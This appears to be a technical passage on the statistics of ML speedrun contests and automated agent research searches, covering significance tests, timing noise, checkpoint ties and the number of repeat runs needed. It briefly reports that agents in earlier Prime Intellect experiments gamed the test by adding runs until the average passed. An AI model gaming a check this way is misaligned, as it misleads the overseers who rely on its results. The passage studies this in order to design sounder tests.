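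| Contest | What an entry must show | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, early 2025 | An average loss of 3.28 or lower, with p < 0.01 | Whether the difference in time is real |
| Speedrun track 3 | (3.28 − average loss) × √runs of at least 0.004 | When to stop adding runs |
| Prime Intellect's version of track 3 | An average loss below 3.27859 on eight fixed seeds | Luck that is specific to those seeds |
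| Parameter Golf | A gain of at least 0.005 nats, with p < 0.01 | Noise in changes that only make the code faster, which are exempt from the test |

The significance test in Jordan's rules for the timed speedrun covers only the loss, not the running time, and this omission matters more as the gains get smaller. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes a change to the attention layers that allowed a schedule 30 steps shorter and cut the record by 0.6 seconds (0.7%), to 81.2 seconds. A machine 0.7% faster would give the same result with no change to the program. When a Parameter Golf participant repeated ndokutovich's evaluation, the time differed by 1%. Small time savings therefore need a comparison on the same machine.

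For eight runs, track 3 requires a margin of 0.004 ÷ √8, or 0.00141, and Prime Intellect uses the same margin. The company estimates that a program has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 nats between runs. The tuned baseline needed 40 more steps to pass the company's check than to qualify for the public leaderboard. Since the margin for eight runs is the same, luck in the original runs or a difference between machines may explain the extra steps.

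More runs can provide evidence for a smaller gain, but only if the entrant chooses the number of runs in advance. An agent that adds runs until the average passes gets another chance to pass by luck with each run. With 31 chances, a one-in-a-thousand risk of passing by luck could rise to as much as 3%. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs and the seeds because agents in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the test.

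The formula also has to be correct, especially if an agent applies it. The shared log *Leaderboard* requires a single run to score below 3.275, but for several runs it requires (3.28 − average loss) ÷ √runs to be *less* than 0.005. Taken literally, this accepts an average of 3.30, which misses the 3.28 target. The intended rule is presumably that the difference *multiplied* by √runs must exceed 0.005.

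Parameter Golf's minimum gain of 0.005 nats, about 0.0018 BPB when tokens average four bytes, gives protection that a significance test alone does not. If the old and new programs each have five runs with a standard deviation of 0.0007 BPB, the measured gain must be about 0.0031 BPB to show at p < 0.01 that the true gain exceeds the minimum.

A test at p < 0.01 is designed for a single claim. If a loop applied it to 100 changes with no effect, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed. At p < 0.001, the chance would still be 10%. A loop therefore needs a stricter threshold, or fresh runs to test the final winner.

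### Ties at 30-second checkpoints

Coarse measurement can hide a difference even when repeated runs agree. Auto-Research Arena's time track checks BPB every 30 seconds and records the time of the first check below 1.05. With Claude Opus 5, four of the search systems reached a best time of 270 seconds. GEAR first reached it after 12 experiments, Arbor after 39, Beam Search after 50 and Heuresis after 99.

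Chen and colleagues use this tie to point out that systems with the same final result can differ greatly in search efficiency. The programs themselves may also differ in speed. A recorded time of 270 seconds means that BPB fell below 1.05 sometime after the 240-second check, so the true times could be almost 30 seconds apart.

The token and step tracks use the same checks, although their results look more precise. The reference program processes about 20 million tokens, or 38 steps, in 30 seconds. The four best token results with Opus 5 were 152.5, 156.2, 159.8 and 164.4 million, within 12 million of one another. On the step track, first and second place were 28 steps apart. More frequent checks could change both rankings.

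Coarse checks also affect which changes an agent keeps. A change that saves 20 seconds may move the recorded time earlier by a whole check or leave it the same. Sequential Search can accept a change that leaves the time the same if BPB improves, but it allows only four such attempts before it requires a strict improvement in the target. Real savings of less than 30 seconds can use up those attempts. Interpolating the crossing point from the scores on either side would reduce the problem, and Chen and colleagues already do this for the reference program in their 60-minute comparison.

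### How many repeat runs a gain needs

The number of runs needed rises with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the gain. For a 1% risk of accepting a useless change and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the usual approximation is

runs of each program = 2 × (2.33 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ gain)² ≈ 20 × (s ÷ gain)²

The table uses s = 0.0025 BPB and ten-minute runs. Its smallest numbers are slightly too low because a few runs give a poor estimate of s.

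| True gain (BPB) | Runs of each program | Total time for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 2 | 40 minutes |
| 0.005 | 5 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.0025 | 20 | 6.7 hours |
| 0.001 | 125 | 42 hours |

A search limited to 100 runs could not confirm even one gain of 0.001 in this way, but it could combine several small changes and test them together. If four changes each gained 0.001 and their gains added up, the test would need only about eight runs of each program. Prime Intellect found that weaker models discarded small gains that did not pass the test alone, while the strongest kept them for further testing and later removed components that had stopped helping.

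Testing in stages also saves runs. The stronger models in Prime Intellect's experiments tested borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when the result seemed to justify the extra runs. With 100 runs, for example, an agent could try 68 changes once, repeat the best eight on two more seeds, and then run the winner and the reference program on eight new seeds each. The final comparison should leave out the earlier runs, because the agent chose the winner partly on lucky results in those runs. This comparison could reliably detect a gain of about 0.004 BPB. Together, the repeats and the final comparison would use about a third of the search budget.

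Changes that only make the code faster take much less compute to test, because an agent can time the steps directly. A 1% increase in speed improves BPB by at most 0.001 in a ten-minute run, so detecting it from the score would take at least 125 runs of each program. On a steady machine, timing a few dozen steps could be enough. Chen and colleagues similarly time how long a finished model takes to generate text, using the median of 30 passes after three warm-up passes.

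Comparing budgets by what agents find under them requires repeating whole searches, which takes far more compute. Prime Intellect reports that two searches with the same model and agent software were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, 43 after 100 experiments and 40 after 300,000 output tokens. If 54 steps is the average gap between two such searches, the standard deviation across searches is about 48 steps. By the formula above, detecting a 50-step difference between two budgets would take 19 searches under each. At 24 hours per search on eight H200s, that is about 7,300 GPU-hours, roughly half of what Prime Intellect's two agents used in their two-week experiment in May.
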